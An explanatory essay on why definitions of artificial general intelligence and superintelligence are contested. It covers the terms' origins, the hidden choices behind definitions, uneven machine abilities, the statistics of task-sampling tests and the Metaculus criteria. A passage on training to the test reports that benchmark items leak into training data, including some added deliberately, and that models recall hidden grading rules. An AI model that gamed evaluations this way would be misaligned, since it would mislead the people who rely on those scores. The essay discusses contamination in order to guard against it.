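# Why definitions of artificial general intelligence and superintelligence are contested, and how a definition by prescribed tasks would work

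## Where the terms AGI and superintelligence come from, and what a definition must fix

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI with broad ability, at roughly human level or above. Artificial superintelligence (ASI, or superintelligence) is AI that far exceeds humans in most or all cognitive work. Both terms contrast with narrow AI, which is built for one kind of task, such as playing chess or filtering spam. Most people in the field would accept these definitions as a start, but would disagree about how broad the ability must be, which human sets the level, and whether any existing system qualifies.

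The disagreement matters in practice because several AI companies name AGI as their goal and some governments use the term in their strategies. It also makes announcements hard to judge. When OpenAI suggested in September 2026 that AGI had arrived or was close, Musser pointed out in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that AGI had arrived years earlier by some older definitions, while AI systems still lacked essential faculties by others.

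### The origin of "AGI"

The earliest known use of the term "artificial general intelligence" is in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a paper Mark Gubrud, a researcher at the University of Maryland, wrote for a 1997 conference on molecular nanotechnology. He feared an arms race in which automated factories would produce weapons faster than diplomats could react, and he needed a name for the kind of AI that could run those factories. By "advanced artificial general intelligence" he meant systems that rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed, can reason with general knowledge, and can replace human intelligence in essentially any phase of industrial or military operations. His examples include managing a mine, piloting an airplane and planning a battle. Such systems did not have to be conscious, as long as they could do the work of human brains in these roles.

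The term did not spread from Gubrud's paper. Around 2002, Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on AI with broad capabilities at the human level and beyond. As Goertzel recounts in a 2011 blog post, *Who coined the term "AGI"?*, the provisional title was "Real AI", which he knew was too controversial. In a 2013 MIRI interview, *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field*, he conceded that narrow AI is also real AI in its own sense. He emailed friends for suggestions, and Shane Legg, who had worked for him and later co-founded DeepMind, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". Springer published the book under that title in 2005, and Goertzel heard about Gubrud's paper only afterwards.

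Goertzel had two objections to "strong AI", a term the futurist Ray Kurzweil was already using. The first was that its natural opposite, "weak AI", is a needlessly insulting label for something like Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion. The second was that philosophers already used "strong AI" for a thesis about whether a machine that behaves as if it had a mind really has one.

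In Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell describes the term AGI as a reaction to projects like Deep Blue by some researchers who thought their colleagues had become absorbed in single tasks and had lost sight of broadly capable machines. Joanna Bryson, who worked in AI at the time, remembers the term as a pejorative. It divided the field into people doing real AI work and people supposedly wasting their time, although much of the "narrow" work later contributed to general progress.

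The term "AGI" began as a contrast, which was enough for a book title and a research community but left open what a system would have to do to qualify. Goertzel knew this, and wrote that no real-world intelligence will ever be totally general and that nobody has a totally clear idea of what "intelligence" means.

### The origin of "superintelligence"

The idea of superintelligence is older. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the statistician I. J. Good imagined a machine that would far outdo even the cleverest person at "all the intellectual activities". Vernor Vinge quotes the passage at length in *Technological Singularity*, the essay that made the idea popular. Good reasoned that, because designing machines is an intellectual activity, an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one still, leading to an "intelligence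 explosion". He thought it more likely than not that someone would build the first such machine within the twentieth century.

That argument depends on the word "all". A machine that surpassed people at most intellectual activities might still be poor at designing machines, and then no explosion would follow.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom supplied the definition of superintelligence that later writers took up. *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998) defines it as an intellect that is "much smarter than the best human brains" at almost everything, and counts social skills, wisdom and creativity in science among the things it must be better at. The intellect could run on one computer, a network or cultured brain tissue, and it might or might not have experiences. Bostrom ruled out companies and the scientific community, which can do things that no individual can, because they are not intellects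 and do worse than a single brain in many fields. For example, nobody can hold a real-time conversation with "the scientific community".

He later used the same term for machines that "greatly exceed the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest", as quoted in the essay *agi (disambiguation)*. This wording compares machines with "humans" instead of the best human brains, so, read literally, it sets an easier standard.

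### Reporting a meaning and prescribing one

Some disputes about AGI persist because one side is reporting what the term means while the other is stipulating a meaning for it. Hitchcock draws this distinction in *Definition*. Reporting a meaning is making a claim about how people already use a term, and the claim can be wrong, as a dictionary entry can. Stipulating a meaning is setting how readers are to take the term in a given setting. In one of Hitchcock's examples, a school superintendent stipulates what "segregation" will mean so that the schools can comply with a court's ban. A critic can object that the superintendent's definition serves the ban badly, but cannot refute it by pointing to ordinary usage.

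A descriptive definition reports how a term is used, while a prescriptive one stipulates what it will mean. An accurate descriptive definition of "AGI" would have to list several conflicting senses, so we couldn't use it to decide whether a particular system is an AGI. For that we need a prescriptive definition.

This does not make prescription a free-for-all. Making a vague term precise is partly reporting and partly stipulating, on Hitchcock's account, and a definition of AGI that let in pocket calculators would break no rule of logic but would be useless to people who care about the subject. (Hitchcock also recognises a third act, advocating, in which the definer uses the definition to take a position on an issue. With money and reputations riding on the term, this happens to "AGI" as well.)

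What causes most of the confusion, I would put it no more strongly than the literature does, is disguise.

Aguilera Briones (2026) observes in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* that most definitions of AGI are stipulations with hidden parameters, although they read like descriptions. For example, "better than the average human at cognitive tasks" depends on unstated choices about which humans, which tasks, and what conditions of access and effort.

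### Five choices

Anyone who defines AGI makes at least five choices, openly or by default: which tasks the system must do, which humans it is compared with, how well it must perform, how autonomously it must work, and what cost, time and tools are allowed.

The tasks expected of AGI have narrowed over time, so machines could come closer to meeting the definition without improving. In 1970 the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky expected machines that would read Shakespeare and also grease a car. The later "coffee test" required a machine to enter a stranger's home and make a pot of coffee. Robots continued to struggle with objects, and common definitions of AGI lost their connection with the physical world, as Mitchell told Scientific American. AGI came to mean mastery of cognitive tasks, and then of whatever a person could do at a computer with an internet connection. According to Science News' *As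 AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky*, some definitions have since narrowed further, to most of the economically valuable tasks in that set.

Definitions usually compare machines with "humans" without specifying which humans. *Pathways to AGI* (2026), which compares the companies' definitions, notes that this could mean the best human at each task, a randomly selected one, or an average over all humanity. The median adult cannot read a chest X-ray or translate from Finnish, so on tasks that need training the median sets almost no standard, while the best specialist sets a very high one. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) goes further, arguing that "human-level" does not name a coherent property because there is no canonical set of tasks on which to compare people with machines and no agreed way to combine the results. That seems right about the phrase on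 its own, but it does not rule out a definition that specifies the tasks and the group of people.

Besides choosing which humans to compare a system with, a definition must specify whether the system has to match them, beat them narrowly, or beat them by a wide margin. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as systems that "outperform" humans, while other definitions require only that AGI match them.

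The companies differ outright on autonomy. OpenAI's charter describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems". *Taking a responsible path to AGI* (2025), by Dragan, Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind, treats agentic capabilities (the capacity to plan and carry out actions) as something to integrate with AGI. A system that answered every question superbly and never acted on its own could therefore count as AGI under Google DeepMind's wording but not under OpenAI's.

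Test conditions get the least attention, and they can reverse a result. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites a comparison in Stanford's 2025 AI Index of AI agents and human experts on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. The top agents scored about four times as high as the experts with two hours per task, but half as high with 32 hours. Those agents are long out of date, so the figures are weak evidence of who would win now, but an examiner still has to pick a time limit. The budget matters too. Science News reported that in early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model cost about $30 per puzzle in its efficient mode on a reasoning test called ARC-AGI, and about $3,000 in a less efficient mode. *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026) criticizes definitions based on breadth of tasks more generally for counting outputs but not costs.

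The table compares four definitions on the five choices. The last column is from *AGI*, a briefing by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems.

| Choice | Gubrud, 1997 | OpenAI charter, 2018 | Google DeepMind, 2025 | METR, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Essentially any phase of industrial or military operations | Most economically valuable work | Most cognitive tasks | Vast majority of non-physical work, including months-long projects |
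| Comparator | The human brain | "Humans" | "Humans" | Experts |
| Level | Rival or surpass | Outperform | At least as capable | Expert level |
| Autonomy | Implied: replaces human brains | "Highly autonomous" | Not stated | Implied: automates the work |
| Cost, time and tools | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |

### What a short definition leaves open

Google DeepMind's full definition of AGI is "AI that's at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks". It settles only one of the five choices, the level of performance, by specifying that matching humans is enough.

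The word "cognitive" only roughly specifies which tasks count. *agi (disambiguation)* raises the question of whether it covers doing one's taxes, writing a poem, negotiating a salary or falling in love. "Most" is also hard to define. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) identifies this problem in OpenAI's charter, which uses the same word. A definition needs more than a percentage, because there is no fixed way to count tasks. Translation could be one task, or one task for every pair of languages. Splitting programming into fifty tasks while counting childcare as one would largely decide whether a system can do "most" of them.

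Whether a system counts as an AGI also depends on the comparator, the meaning of "most", and the budget, as an invented example shows. Suppose that examiners agree on 100 cognitive tasks, and that a system matches the median adult on 90 of them, the median professional on 60, and the top one percent of professionals on 20. If "most" means more than half, the system is an AGI when compared with the median adult or the median professional, but not when compared with the top one percent. If "most" means at least 90 percent, it is an AGI only when compared with the median adult. Now suppose that it needs thousands of dollars of computing per attempt on 30 of the 60 tasks where it matches the median professional. Under a modest budget it matches the median professional on only 30 tasks, so it is not an AGI by that comparison even if "most" means more than half.

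AI News reported that Google DeepMind's longer safety paper of April 2025 used a stricter definition, "Exceptional AGI", meaning a system at the 99th percentile of skilled adults across a wide range of non-physical tasks. Most readers of the short version would assume a far lower standard.

### Jaggedness

All this matters more because machine abilities improve unevenly. A system is superhuman at some tasks and below human level at others, which is usually called jaggedness. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) connects the idea with a 2023 field experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues, in which AI substantially improved management consultants' performance on some realistic tasks and worsened it on others that appeared similar.

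In 2026, AI performs much better on some tasks than on others. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) lists among recent achievements a proof that solutions to the forced version of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can break down in finite time. It also lists the translation of a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks. Yet robots succeed at only 12 percent of real household tasks, according to the 2026 AI Index, cited in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*.

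If a system's ability were a single number, the same for every task, the choice of tasks in a definition would make no difference. A definition about office work and one about housework would be met on the same day, as long as both used the same comparator. The choice of comparator would still matter, because the system would surpass the median adult before it surpassed the best expert, but with fast progress the two dates might be close together. Disagreement about the right definition would then matter little.

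When a system's abilities are uneven, people who agree on what it can do can still disagree by years about when AGI arrives. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig of Stanford argued in 2023 that it already had, because language models could do things for which nobody had directly trained them. Musser reports that Agüera y Arcas thinks generality came with language and is separate from how well a system performs. In his view, a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general but barely articulate. By the coffee test, AGI has not yet arrived.

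Jaggedness also narrows the gap between AGI and superintelligence. If a definition requires human-level performance on every task, a system won't meet it until its weakest ability reaches human level, and by then its strongest abilities may be far beyond any human's. In 1997, Gubrud already thought that AI would probably develop in "varied and unexpected forms, bypassing human equivalence", in which case there may never be a machine that is simply as capable as a person.

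## How a definition by prescribed tasks would work

When a system's abilities are uneven, the choice of tasks largely determines when AGI is said to have arrived. A task-based definition makes that choice explicit in advance by specifying the tasks, a pass mark and the test conditions. Any system that passes counts as an AGI.

The main attraction of defining AGI by prescribed tasks is that people who disagree about what intelligence is can still agree on whether a system has passed. One person may think intelligence is the ability to learn and another may think it is a collection of separate skills, but both can see whether a robot has made coffee. Adams, Arel and colleagues (2012), a group of twelve researchers who had worked together around a 2009 workshop on AGI, took roughly this position in *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence*. They wrote that AGI researchers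 had no consensus on what general intelligence is but could generally agree on a pragmatic goal.

A task-based claim can also be shown to be false, whereas nobody can refute the claim that a system matches humans "at most cognitive tasks" until someone specifies the tasks.

Finally, the examiners need no theory of mind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* separates two kinds of question about such tests: whether a machine passes, which is empirical, and whether passing shows that it thinks, which is conceptual. A task-based definition stipulates that passing is enough, so only the empirical question remains. (Critics can still reject the stipulation, on the ground that the tasks don't measure intelligence.)

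### Earlier tests, from conversation to coffee

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, the mathematician Alan Turing (1950) considered defining "machine" and "think" by their normal use, but rejected this because it would turn "Can machines think?" into a question for an opinion poll. He replaced the question with a test based on a game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and has to work out which is which, while the man tries to mislead the interrogator. The new question is whether the interrogator is wrong as often when a machine takes the man's part.

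The imitation game already compares the machine with a human, has a pass mark, and is broad, since the interrogator can ask about almost anything. In Turing's sample questions, the interrogator asks for a sonnet, a sum and a chess move. Turing also suggested using many interrogators and compiling statistics. He predicted that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 percent chance of identifying the machine after five minutes.

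The weakness of Turing's game is that it rewards imitation. In his sample addition problem, the answer comes after a 30-second pause and is wrong by 100, which makes it more convincingly human. Turing also saw that a machine might think very differently from a person and lose the game for that reason. *If Not Turing's Test, Then What?* (Cohen, 2005) summarises other complaints, including that the test is too behavioural, too dependent on language and not grounded in the physical world.

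Nils Nilsson, one of the early leaders of AI, proposed a test based on jobs instead of conversation. Foresight Institute's *Robo habilis* quotes his 2005 proposal for an "employment test", in which AI programs must be able to do the jobs people ordinarily do. The test measures progress by the fraction of those jobs the programs can do acceptably. Nilsson expected colleagues to protest that this was far too difficult, and answered that humans do all of those things. He later decided that being able to automate a job was enough, even if no one had done so, because many jobs would disappear, as making buggy whips had.

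The coffee test came from a 2007 remark by Steve Wozniak, Apple's co-founder, who doubted that a robot would ever make coffee in an unfamiliar house. Adams and colleagues turned the remark into rules. The robot starts at the front door, knocks or rings, explains itself, finds the kitchen, makes coffee to the householder's taste and serves it in another room. The householder has no connection with the developers and no special knowledge of robots. The robot may ask questions, but nobody may help it physically. The robot is compared with a ten-year-old who has had a week of practice in various homes.

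This is only one task, but it is hard to prepare for because the developers do not know which house they will get. They could store the details of every coffee machine on the market, but programming every sequence of movements for every kitchen would be impractical.

Goertzel's "robot college student test" covers a wider range of tasks. In his 2012 version, a robot enrols at a university, takes classes as human students do, and gets its degree. The university sets dozens of assessments, none written with the robot in mind.

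MIRI's *What is AGI?* (2013) lists the Turing test, the coffee test, the student test and the employment test, apparently from easiest to hardest. In 2026 the coffee test looks harder than the student test, because language models now handle much of the written work of a degree while robots still fail at most household tasks.

People had misjudged tasks in this way before. In 1958, the AI pioneer Allen Newell and two colleagues suggested that a successful chess machine would seem to have reached the core of human intellect. In 1976, I. J. Good still thought that a grandmaster-level program would bring an ultraintelligent machine very close. Deep Blue later beat the world champion, but it could only play chess. MIRI adds that an AI scientist of the 1960s might well have mistaken a self-driving car for an AGI. But Google built one partly by mapping nearly every road in advance.

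If experts are this bad at guessing which tasks require general intelligence, a definition shouldn't depend on one task or on a few that experts choose.

### Ng's test, in which the judge picks the work

The computer scientist Andrew Ng combined Turing's judge, who can ask about anything, with Nilsson's emphasis on work. His "Turing-AGI Test," proposed in *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence* (Ng, 2026), gives the subject, either an AI or a skilled professional, a computer with internet access and ordinary software such as a browser and Zoom. A judge designs several days of work and does not reveal it in advance. For example, the subject might train as a call-center operator and then take calls, with feedback along the way. The AI passes if it does the work as well as a skilled human.

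Ng wants the tasks kept secret because developers tune their models, at least indirectly, to any published set of questions. A fixed set also covers only a narrow part of intelligence, while a judge who can ask for anything can look for gaps. Ng wants a demanding test partly to counter hype, because businesses that predict AGI within a few quarters usually set a much lower bar than the public imagines. The test also rewards good work instead of the human mannerisms that Turing's game rewards. In the Loebner Prize, an annual contest based on that game, simulating typing errors helped programs fool the judges.

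Ng's proposal is incomplete as a definition, though, because it does not specify how many jobs a system must pass, who the judges are, or what happens when they disagree. A system could pass once because the assignment was easy or the judge was lenient.

### Building the definition

The first step is to declare the pool, the full collection of tasks the definition covers. Nilsson (2008) had such a pool in mind in *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence & Cognitive Science*, a set of lecture slides that samples jobs from a list of more than 1,500, including roofer's helper, geographer and marriage counselor. Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) used a more detailed pool. They took more than 3,000 tasks from O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations, and collected more than 17,000 evaluations of AI performance from workers in those jobs. They kept only text-based tasks, so passing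 a sample of them would support a claim only about text-based work.

Whoever chooses the tasks has a lot of power. Aguilera Briones observes that performance on a set of tasks is only as general as the set, and that the party making the claim chooses it. Using an existing list that was compiled for another purpose reduces this problem. Such a list doesn't settle how to count tasks, but examiners can weight each task by the hours people spend on it, so that splitting a job into many entries doesn't change its total weight.

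Next, the examiners turn entries in the pool into concrete items. For example, the entry "Do the bookkeeping for a small business" could become an item about one bakery's receipts for March. Adams and colleagues recommend moderately broad kinds of task in environments that are not fixed in advance, such as an arbitrary textbook instead of a named one.

MIRI suggested using vocational exams as items, such as the written and driving tests for a commercial driver's license. This is convenient but risky because, as Ernest Davis explains in an essay for the OECD, human exams are meant to compare people or judge their fitness for a task, and their designers assume that candidates share the basic features of human intelligence. A driving examiner, for example, does not check whether the candidate can tell a child from a mailbox. Samples of the actual work are therefore safer items than exams.

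The definition then needs a human comparison group and a pass mark for each item. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, working with the same instructions, response format and tools as the AI. That sample suits everyday tasks, but if the items are jobs, the AI should be compared with people who do those jobs. No individual could match the median practitioner in 1,500 occupations, and MIRI concedes that its version is a bit "unfair" for this reason. MIRI responds that many unusually skilled people could pass nearly all the exams if they had a lifetime to train for each, and that an AGI could train itself much faster. Even so, supporters of this kind of definition should admit that it sets a standard no actual human meets.

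The single-system rule requires one system to attempt every task. Adams and colleagues worried about a "big switch statement", in which developers write a narrow program for each task and add simple software to select the right one. Announcements can easily obscure whether results came from the same system. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof, made public within days of claims that GPT-6 Astra was an AGI, came from a different and more capable internal model.

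It is less clear what counts as one system, since a commercial product may route requests among several models. A workable rule is that the developers submit one product and may not change it between tasks, though the product may do its own routing. Similarly, Adams and colleagues allowed the system to learn and even change its own structure, but a new task must not require a programmer to step in.

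The definition also has to limit what a system may cost and how much help it may get. A natural limit on cost is the wage of the person who would otherwise do the task. Help includes the harness, the software around a model that supplies memory, tools and instructions. On ARC-AGI-3, a test set in unfamiliar game-like environments, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent with the standard harness and 99.9 percent with an adapter that preserved its reasoning between requests. Either figure may suit a given purpose, but the definition has to specify the allowed setup before the test.

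People with no stake in the verdict should judge the results, without knowing whether a person or a machine produced the work. The definition should name these judges, or at least the procedure for appointing them, and include a rule for settling disagreements. It should also prohibit changes to the task list during a test and require that any later change create a new version with its own date.

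An invented definition that follows these steps might read:

> A system is an AGI under the 2027 list if it passes at least 87 of 100 tasks. Examiners draw the tasks at random from the declared pool after the developer has frozen the system. The system passes a task if independent graders, who do not know who did the work, rate its work at least as highly as that of a median practitioner with the same tools and time. Each task may cost no more than the practitioner's wage, and no person may help the system.

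This definition is far longer than the companies' definitions, and a real one would need an appendix for the pool. Two groups of examiners who followed it would usually reach the same verdict, except when a system was close to the threshold.

### Pass all, or pass most

A definition could require a system to pass every task on the list, which seems to suit the word "general". A system could then fail because of one task that is badly worded or depends on an obscure skill. *The Relativity of AGI* argues formally that scoring a system by its worst result is unstable, because adding a single adversarially chosen task can sharply lower the score.

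The alternative is a "k of n" rule, which requires a system to pass at least k of the n tasks. Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage, for example, set the threshold at eight of ten. Suppose examiners draw ten tasks at random from a pool, and call the share of the pool's tasks that a system can do its "pool pass rate". The table shows how likely a system with a given pool pass rate is to satisfy each rule.

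| Pool pass rate | Chance of passing 10 of 10 | Chance of passing at least 8 of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | over 99.9% |
| 95% | 60% | 99% |
| 90% | 35% | 93% |
| 80% | 11% | 68% |
| 60% | 0.6% | 17% |
| 50% | 0.1% | 5% |

If a system must pass all ten tasks, one that can do 95 percent of the pool fails four times in ten. If it must pass only eight, that system almost never fails, but one that can do only 60 percent of the pool passes about one time in six. With ten tasks, no pass mark avoids both errors. More tasks help. Under the invented definition above, a system that can do 90 percent of the pool passes 88 percent of the time, and one that can do 80 percent passes only 5 percent of the time.

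The k-of-n rule can pass a system that fails at an entire category of work, a flaw that jaggedness makes worse. If care work is a tenth of the pool, a system that fails at all of it could still pass 87 of 100 tasks. Many people would refuse to call that system general. The definition could add a minimum for each major category, such as half of its tasks, but each minimum would bring back some of the veto power that the k-of-n rule removed. How many to add depends on whether one takes generality to mean doing most things or having no large gaps.

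### What a run of passes shows

A list of tasks can be a sample, so it doesn't have to include everything people can do. No list could, because people can do indefinitely many things, and a hundred tasks are a tiny fraction of them. Like pollsters, who interview only some of the population, examiners can set only some of the tasks, as long as they draw them at random from a pool they have declared.

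If the pool pass rate is p, the chance of ten passes in a row on random draws is p¹⁰. At p = 0.5, that chance is about one in a thousand, so a perfect score is good evidence that p is higher. By convention, statisticians rule out values of p that would produce a result this good less than one time in twenty. Solving p¹⁰ = 0.05 gives p = 0.74. Ten passes out of ten therefore support a pool pass rate of at least 74 percent, with 95 percent confidence (one-sided, since only the lower limit matters here).

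For eight passes out of ten, the examiners add up the chances of getting eight, nine or ten passes and solve 45p⁸(1−p)² + 10p⁹(1−p) + p¹⁰ = 0.05. The answer is about 0.49, so a system that scores eight out of ten might be able to do only about half of the pool.

| Result on random tasks | Pool pass rate it supports (95% confidence, one-sided) |
|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | at least 5% |
| 8 of 10 | at least 49% |
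| 9 of 10 | at least 61% |
| 10 of 10 | at least 74% |
| 29 of 29 | at least 90% |
| 87 of 100 | at least 80% |
| 59 of 59 | at least 95% |
| 92 of 93 | at least 95% |

A claim that a system can do 95 percent of the pool needs 59 straight passes, because 59 is the smallest n for which 0.95ⁿ falls below 0.05. One failure raises the requirement to 93 tasks, so a short list can't support a strong claim. Even a system that could do 99 percent of the pool would fail at least one of 59 tasks almost half the time. The size of the pool hardly matters, and 59 tasks provide about as much evidence for a pool of 1,500 jobs as for one of 150,000.

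If passing Ng's test means completing one assignment from one judge, the first row of the table shows that a pass would support a pool pass rate of only 5 percent, even if the assignment were chosen at random. The test would need dozens of judges or dozens of assignments to support a claim about most work.

These bounds depend entirely on the random draw, so they do not apply to hand-picked tasks. Suppose a pool contains 1,500 tasks and a system can do 150 of them. If ten tasks are drawn at random, the system's chance of passing all ten is less than one in a billion. But a promoter who knows the system well can pick ten of the 150 and get a perfect score every time. Without further information, ten passes on hand-picked tasks show only that the system can do those ten tasks.

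A sceptic's list is biased in the other direction. Passing tasks that a clever sceptic chose because machines fail at them is impressive and may well be better evidence than passing random ones. But nobody can measure how strong that evidence is without knowing how good the sceptic is at finding weaknesses.

Two less obvious mistakes also invalidate the calculation. The first is to pick one workplace at random, set ten tasks there, and count them as ten random draws when there was only one. The second is to ignore repeated attempts, which make a lucky pass more likely. If developers submit twenty systems that can each do half of the tasks in the pool, the chance that at least one scores at least eight out of ten is about two in three. The definition therefore has to limit attempts or raise the pass mark to allow for them.

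According to *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026), a test supports conclusions about the world only if it has enough items, the items represent the cases of interest, and the results hold beyond those particular items. Drawing tasks at random makes them representative only of the declared pool. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) argues that a finite set of tasks can support bounded generalisations if the way of producing and sampling items is defensible, but that it doesn't establish ability on kinds of task that the process never represented. Passing tests in law, mathematics, coding and spatial reasoning fits the hypothesis of a general capability without proving it. The verdict of a task-based definition therefore means "general across this pool", and whether that is enough to call a system generally intelligent depends almost entirely on how broad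 the pool is.

*On the Measure of a Model* (2025) proposes judging generality on a diverse, representative sample of tasks chosen at the time of evaluation, rather than on a fixed list of core tasks. This keeps the test up to date, but the sample has to represent some larger pool of tasks. If nobody declares that pool beforehand, critics can't check whether the sample was fair.

### Training to the test

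If developers know the questions, a score may measure memory instead of ability. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) describes how test items reach a model's training data. Web crawlers collect the test files, or blog posts and teaching materials that discuss the answers. Developers may fine-tune a model on similar questions and answers, and some deliberately include the test items to rank higher on a leaderboard.

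Evidence from late 2026 indicates that the problem is getting worse. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reproduces two recent studies. In one, Lo and Lo found that strong scores on familiar tasks drop sharply after slight changes to the requirements or the starting code. In the other, Schaeffer and Räuker found signs that the model Kimi K3.1 Pro recalled hidden grading rules that were not in its instructions. The paper also reports that base models, which have had only the first stage of training, can reproduce complete test questions and reference answers that are not in their input.

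Examiners can't reliably correct for this afterwards. According to *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026), a review of 55 studies found no detection method that works consistently across types of contamination, levels of access to the model and stages of training. Examiners can still catch individual cases. Deng and colleagues hid a wrong answer in multiple-choice questions and found that some commercial models could guess it, which is hard to explain unless the models had seen the questions. But a model may have seen the questions even if a test like this finds no sign of it.

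*Test of Time* (2025) describes another check, which compares a model's scores on questions released before and after the end of its training data. Researchers have used it with LiveCodeBench and LiveBench. A drop on the newer questions suggests memorisation, but they may just be harder.

It is better to prevent the problem by doing things in the right order. The developer first freezes the system and deposits a fingerprint of its files, so that nobody can swap it later. The examiners draw the tasks and write the items only after that, so nobody can have trained the system on them. They use each item once and then publish it. Keeping a fixed test secret is weaker, as the Kimi case suggests, because its contents could leak each time it is used.

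Developers can still practise on the pool because it is public, though how much this matters depends on the tasks. *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence* (2025) argues that a benchmark is appropriate when its task is the goal, as in reading X-rays, but misleading when the task stands in for something else. The paper gives the example of Winogrande, a set of language puzzles meant to require common sense, which a model might solve by exploiting statistical patterns. Following the philosopher Ned Block, it concludes that performing a task doesn't show general intelligence, because a system can reach the right answer in many ways.

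This objection applies less to a pool of real work than to a pool of puzzles. A system that has practised bookkeeping until it can keep any bakery's books can do the job, however it learned. If developers manage this for most of 3,000 kinds of task, they have built what the definition describes. They would also have less reason to write a big switch statement, because the easiest way to prepare for so many unseen items is probably to build a system that learns.

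Practice can hide how the system copes with tasks outside the pool. To check this, examiners could borrow from Ng and let judges add some tasks of their own. Adams and colleagues proposed a similar test for video games, a contest that included games unknown to the developers beforehand. The judges' tasks would not be a random sample, so the examiners should report results on them separately from the main score.

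### Lists that age

Jobs disappear, new ones appear, and a task that was a good test one year may be trivial or widely leaked a few years later. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) argues that how informative a score is depends on the benchmark's age, exposure, mix of difficulty and governance. Easy items are the most likely to appear word for word in training data, so as a test ages, more of the remaining evidence comes from its hardest items.

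A partial remedy is to define the kinds of task and leave the particular questions open. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) does this with its tasks, so that examiners can use the best tests available at the time. But the kinds of task also become outdated, and someone will eventually have to revise them. Aguilera Briones thinks this allows abuse, because anyone who dislikes a verdict can expand or narrow the set of tasks afterwards.

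Dated versions make such changes visible. A system that passed the 2027 list keeps that result even if it fails the 2030 list, and someone who says that it "isn't really AGI" has to name the version they mean. The drawback is that several verdicts will circulate at once, and journalists will probably leave the year out of headlines.

Revising the task pool can reverse the verdict on a system that hasn't changed. *The Relativity of AGI* proves that if there is any task that a system fails, shifting enough of the pool's weight onto that task makes the system fail the definition. The paper describes the necessary shift as arbitrarily small, which is too strong, because the size depends on how far the system is above the pass mark. If the definition requires a true pass rate of 90 percent across the pool, a system at 91 percent drops to 89 percent when 2 percent of the pool, chosen at random,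 is replaced with tasks that it can't do. For a system at 99 percent, more than 9 percent of the pool would have to be replaced before it failed. If examiners publish the score along with the verdict, readers can see whether a system passed narrowly or by a wide margin.

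## Two task lists put to use: the Metaculus questions and the Marcus–Brundage bet

People have used two task lists of this kind to make forecasts and bet money. Metaculus, a website that pools volunteers' forecasts, uses one to resolve a question about "weakly general" AI, and a companion question has a harder list. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of generative AI, and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who left OpenAI in 2024, drew up their list for a bet. In both cases, the authors picked the tasks by hand instead of drawing them at random from a pool.

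### "Weakly general AI"

Anthony (2020), in *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, opened the question in January 2020. Forecasters give a date by which somebody will have built, tested and announced a single unified software system that can do all of the following:

- reliably pass a Turing test of the type that would win the silver prize in the Loebner contest;
- score at least 90 percent on a robust set of Winograd schemas, which are short puzzles about what a pronoun refers to;
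- reach the 75th percentile of human students (600 points in 2016) on the mathematics section of an SAT exam from about 2015 to 2020, using only images of the pages and with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data;
- learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the screen and the standard controls, and explore all 24 rooms in the equivalent of less than 100 hours of real-time play.

The criteria describe each of these tasks as easy for a typical college-educated person. "Unified" is a version of the single-system rule. The system must be integrated enough, for example, to explain its reasoning on an SAT problem or report its progress while it plays.

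**The Turing test.** The best-known evidence is a 2025 study by Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen of the University of California, San Diego. Each interrogator held two five-minute text conversations at once, one with a person and one with a machine, then said which was the person. When the researchers told GPT-4.5 to adopt a humanlike persona, interrogators took it for the human 73 percent of the time, so they did worse than chance. They took GPT-4o, which was given no persona, for the human 21 percent of the time, about as often as ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s.

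That easily beats Turing's prediction, which was also about five-minute conversations. Whether it meets the Metaculus criterion is less clear. The site's administrators have interpreted "Loebner silver" as an adversarial test with reasonably well-informed judges, because past Loebner judges tested the chatbots with Winograd schemas, but Jones and Bergen recruited students and online participants. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023) argues that this is the hardest of the four criteria because it is the only one with an opponent. A judge who knows where language models go wrong can target those weaknesses, whereas an exam paper cannot adapt. Nobody won the silver prize, and the contest no longer runs, so somebody would have to stage a substitute that the administrators accept.

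**Winograd schemas.** In the classic example, "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big," the word "it" refers to the trophy. If "big" is changed to "small", "it" refers to the suitcase. GPT-4 scored 87.5 percent on WinoGrande, a large set of such puzzles, according to OpenAI's 2023 report, just short of the required score. Models have improved a great deal since then, and this criterion is unlikely to still be an obstacle.

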